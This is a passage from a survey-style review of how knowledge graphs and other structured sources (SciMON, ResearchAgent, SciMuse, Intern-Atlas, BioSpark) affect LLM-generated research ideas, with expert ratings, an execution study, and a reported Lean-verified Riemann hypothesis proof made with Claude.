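For SciMON, Wang and colleagues built a graph from 67,408 papers on language processing. A program extracted triples stating that a method is used for a task, but a manual check found that about a third of the extracted relations were wrong. GPT-4 then received a problem, a term to focus on, a few worked examples and the term's neighbours in the graph. In one case, the problem was how a language model could keep absorbing information from new sources, and the term was "knowledge acquisition". Its neighbours included "image matching" and "collaborative web text annotation editor", which don't seem very helpful. The problem came from a paper that had proposed enlarging the model while preserving its existing functions.

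ResearchAgent, a system by Baek, Jauhar and colleagues (2024), in *ResearchAgent*, starts from one influential paper and adds others connected to it by citations. It also draws on a store of entities, meaning named things and concepts, from about 50,000 papers. The store records how often each pair of entities appears together. The system looks for entities that the chosen papers do not mention, and ranks each candidate e by

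score(e) = P(e) × P(e₁ | e) × P(e₂ | e) × …

Here P(e) measures how common e is, e₁, e₂ and so on are the entities in the chosen papers, and P(e₁ | e) measures how often e₁ appears alongside e. GPT-4 receives the papers and the highest-ranked entities, then writes a research problem, a method and an experiment. It revises them using feedback from language models prompted to act as reviewers.

For a paper that catalogued the cells of a fruit fly's brain, the entities included the gene-editing technique CRISPR and the genes PINK1 and Parkin. ResearchAgent proposed altering these genes to study how differences in the brain's wiring affect learning and memory. The list also included "Romani people". For a paper about small language models, the list included the London, Midland and Scottish Railway, probably because the program misread "LMs", the paper's abbreviation for language models. The prompt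 includes a warning to GPT-4 that some entities may be irrelevant.

*Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (Gu and Krenn, 2024) describes SciMuse, a system that proposes joint projects for two scientists. It uses a knowledge graph of 123,128 concepts, in which two concepts are linked if they appear together in the title or abstract of any of more than 58 million papers. SciMuse gives GPT-4 one concept from each scientist's recent work and up to seven of each scientist's recent paper titles. GPT-4 suggests four settings in which the concepts could be combined, criticises them and summarises its criticism. It does this three times before writing a project title, an aim and two research questions.

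The links in these three graphs record that a method is used for a task or that two terms appear together, but not why a method works or when it fails.

### Expert ratings with and without the graph

Six experts in language processing judged SciMON's ideas for 50 problems. They found 73% of GPT-4's ideas helpful without the graph and 66% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of them then compared the two versions directly and judged the version with the graph more technically detailed in 48% of pairs and more novel in 45%. Nearly all the other pairs were ties. The graph seems to have added some novelty and detail without making the ideas more helpful. Some of the detail may have been terms copied from the graph, as in Sourav and colleagues' battery study.

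GPT-4's ideas were still shallow. In 85% of comparisons, the experts judged the original paper's idea to be significantly more novel and more technically detailed, even though GPT-4 had been given a focus term from that idea.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 revise any idea that was too similar to earlier papers. Of the revised ideas, 54.4% became more novel without the graph and 46.7% with it. In one example that used solutions from related papers, a "pause prediction model" for finding boundaries in speech became "Adaptive Speech Unit Boundary Detection", which combined attention mechanisms with reinforcement learning. The new version mostly adds popular methods, though it sounds more technical. The original paper proposed a specific module that accumulates sound information step by step until it detects a boundary.

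A smaller medical model gained more from outside knowledge. Two biochemistry experts found 35% of its ideas helpful when it had no added material, 50% when the model was given graph neighbours, and 80% when it was given solutions that earlier papers had proposed for similar problems. Two raters are very few, but this ranking resembles the results for analogies, where AnalogyKB's complete examples helped more than the chains of links in *KnowledgePrompts*.

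Ten researchers rated ideas that ResearchAgent generated from their own papers. They scored the full system above a version without the entities on every criterion, including the originality and feasibility of the research problem, with especially large gains on criteria related to creativity. Baek and colleagues then removed each source or replaced it with random material, and had GPT-4 score the resulting ideas out of 5.

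| Material given to GPT-4 | Problem | Method | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant papers and entities | 4.52 | 4.28 | 4.18 |
| Relevant papers, random entities | 4.41 | 4.19 | 4.13 |
| Relevant papers, no entities | 4.35 | 4.13 | 4.02 |
| Random papers, relevant entities | 4.35 | 4.16 | 4.02 |
| No related papers, relevant entities | 4.26 | 4.08 | 3.97 |
| Only the starting paper | 4.20 | 4.03 | 3.92 |

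Random entities produced about a third to two thirds of the gain from relevant ones, so part of the benefit may come from giving the model something unexpected, as a random cactus could inspire a backpack in Liu, Dubova and colleagues' experiment. The related papers mattered more than the entities.

These differences are small, and GPT-4 was judging ideas that GPT-4 had written. Its scores correlated moderately with the researchers' scores (0.49 to 0.64). But *Intern-Atlas* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that ideas a language model judges to be more novel tend to have less scientific impact later.

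SciMuse had the largest test, in which 110 research group leaders from the Max Planck Society, a German research organisation, rated 4,451 ideas written for them. The prompt stayed the same except for the source of the concepts.

| Concepts given to GPT-4 | Average interest, from 1 to 5 | Ideas rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A pair that a program expected to attract many citations | 2.35 | 23.3% |
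| A random pair from the two scientists' work | 2.45 | 25.2% |
| None, only the paper titles | 2.41 | 26.2% |

The graph did not make the ideas more interesting. The titles already showed GPT-4 what each scientist worked on, so a pair of concept names may have added little that it could not infer. But the leaders rated only interest, so the graph could still have changed the ideas' novelty or feasibility.

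The graph was more useful for selecting ideas afterwards. Gu and Krenn trained a small neural network to predict the ratings from features of the graph, such as how many links a concept has. The group leaders had given a 4 or 5 to about 49% of the network's top five suggestions, compared with 24% of all the suggestions made from concept pairs. But GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, reached 46% by comparing the texts of the ideas, without using the graph or learning from any ratings.

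A newer model's ideas were not clearly more interesting either. Six of the group leaders rated GPT-5.2's ideas 2.58 on average, compared with 2.50 for GPT-4's and 2.47 for ideas that PhD students had written in ten minutes each. These differences are within the margin of error.

### Graphs that record why methods changed

Intern-Atlas, a graph that Wu and colleagues built from about a million AI papers, covers 8,155 methods and records whether one method extends, improves, replaces or adapts another. For each of these links, a language model extracts three quotations from the later paper, describing the problem it addressed, the mechanism it used and the trade-off it accepted. A program discards the link if the quotations do not appear word for word in the paper or if the dates are in the wrong order. To generate ideas, the system searches for parts of the graph that researchers have explored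 little, including kinds of problem that still lack a strong solution.

This is much closer to the detailed domain knowledge that Ding and colleagues had in mind. Wu and colleagues compared ideas generated with and without material from the graph, and report that the graph can support automated idea generation. But their own scoring method uses the same graph, so a high score from it would be weak evidence that the graph had improved an idea.

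If such material helps, the quotations might work as well in plain text as in a graph. *Graph2Idea* (2026) makes a similar comparison by giving a model the same papers as a graph or as ordinary text, and reports that the graph improved novelty, quality and feasibility. Results also got worse without a step in which the model planned research directions, so the graph was not enough by itself. *Tree-of-Ideas* (2026) traces several lines of development through the literature and the problems they left unsolved. Removing the multiple lines reduced novelty and grounding in earlier work more than other qualities.

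These results differ from SciMuse's, perhaps because the graphs contain different information. When given two concept names, the model has to find a reason to combine them, but a record of what earlier methods failed to solve already provides one. This explanation is tentative because the tests also differ in their fields and raters.

### Design analogies from nature

*BioSpark* (Kang, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested a system for design analogies, which borrow a mechanism from a living thing to solve a practical problem. The system starts from AskNature, a website that sorts biological strategies by function. Under "manage impact", for example, it finds the arrangement of minerals in a shark's vertebrae. GPT-4 places the shark in the biological classification of species, and the system looks for branches with few entries. GPT-4 then proposes other species and mechanisms from those branches,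 such as the stingray, whose cartilage has a thin layer of mineral tiles.

AskNature therefore supplies only the starting examples. The system uses the classification to choose where to look next, and GPT-4 generates the new mechanisms from its parametric knowledge. Unlike most uses of structure in earlier sections, this one directs the model towards knowledge it already has but might not have used.

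When a user saves a mechanism, GPT-4 writes two short proposals for applying it to the design problem. One proposal, based on a snail's mucus and muscular foot, was the "Mucus-Glide Bike Mount", a bike rack with a friction-reducing gel coating.

Twelve people spent 20 minutes with BioSpark on one problem and 20 minutes with AskNature and ChatGPT on another. The problems were designing a wheelchair that can climb stairs and designing a bike rack for a car. The paper's first author and a specialist in wheelchair technology scored the ideas without knowing which system had produced them.

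| Average | AskNature and ChatGPT | BioSpark |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 3.9 | 7.1 |
| Value for the problem | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Feasibility | 6.8 | 5.7 |
| Ideas per person | 5.5 | 10.3 |

BioSpark's starting examples came from AskNature, and participants could browse that site in the other condition, so the experiment does not show what the database contributed. The gain came from some combination of the extra species, GPT-4's proposals and the more convenient interface. Participants could keep and edit the proposals, so many of the scores probably reflect GPT-4's ideas as much as their own.

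The judges did not score depth, but the examples give some idea of it. The lowest-scoring idea from AskNature and ChatGPT was to use golden bamboo because it is light and durable, which borrows a material but no mechanism. BioSpark's best idea was a bike rack with springs modelled on a frog's legs, which stretch to fit different bikes, and a flexible frame that absorbs vibration. This idea does borrow a mechanism. According to its description, the rack also "leaps" into a compact form when empty, but this is wordplay and does not explain how the rack folds.

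### When researchers carried out the ideas

Earlier studies had found settings in which reviewers judged language models' research ideas more novel than experts' ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 expert researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some written by other experts and some by a language model. After the ideas were carried out, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the experts' ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. On many measures, the experts' ideas ended up scoring higher.

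This weakens the evidence that adding knowledge helps, because the ratings for SciMON, ResearchAgent and BioSpark were all given to written ideas that had not been carried out. Novelty, which improved in all three studies, was one of the scores that fell after execution. BioSpark's judges had already considered its more novel ideas less feasible.

The execution study did not vary the source of knowledge, so a graph might have prevented some of the decline. A graph that records the trade-offs of earlier methods, as Intern-Atlas does, could plausibly help a model avoid unworkable plans. To test this, researchers would have to carry out ideas written with and without the graph. Such tests may become easier, since *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* notes that coding agents increasingly do the implementation.

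### Mathematical proofs as evidence of depth

The strongest evidence that current models can produce deep work comes from mathematics. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found by working with the company's model Claude. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis, from 1859, states that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. This gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

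Alpöge released the proof only as 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The communities of Lean and Mathlib, a mathematics library written for Lean, certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages had accepted the proof. Two independent tools had also confirmed that it proves the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib.

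Lean verifies that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones, but it does not supply the ideas or facts. Mathlib is closer to a knowledge base because it contains definitions and theorems on which a new proof can build. The proof depends directly on no other library, so its 17 million lines had to include everything else it needed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, in one of the first reactions, told Quanta Magazine that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Much of the knowledge in the proof must therefore have come from Claude, Alpöge or the mathematical literature rather than from Mathlib.

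Alpöge guided Claude over months of repeated work, so it is hard to tell how much Claude could have done alone. OpenAI's release of 377 mathematical results in October 2026 is better evidence of what a model can do alone, because most of them came from a single prompt, according to Torres. A model that can do this is not generally restricted to shallow output, even if GPT-3 was.

However, mathematics is an unusually favourable field. Mathematicians write down their definitions and arguments in full, whereas people rarely write down what everyone knows about string or rubber bands. A proof checker can also reject a faulty attempt at once, so a model can try many times. No comparable checker exists for a bike rack design or an analogy about travel agencies, so the flaws in a weak idea may go unnoticed until someone builds it or tries to use it.

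Depth in a proof also differs from the depth Ding and colleagues wanted in an analogy, which was meant to help people see a problem in a new way. An analogy that nobody could understand would be useless, however much knowledge went into it. Quanta's reporter, however, expected mathematicians to accept the proof before anyone understood it, and Alpöge said that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.
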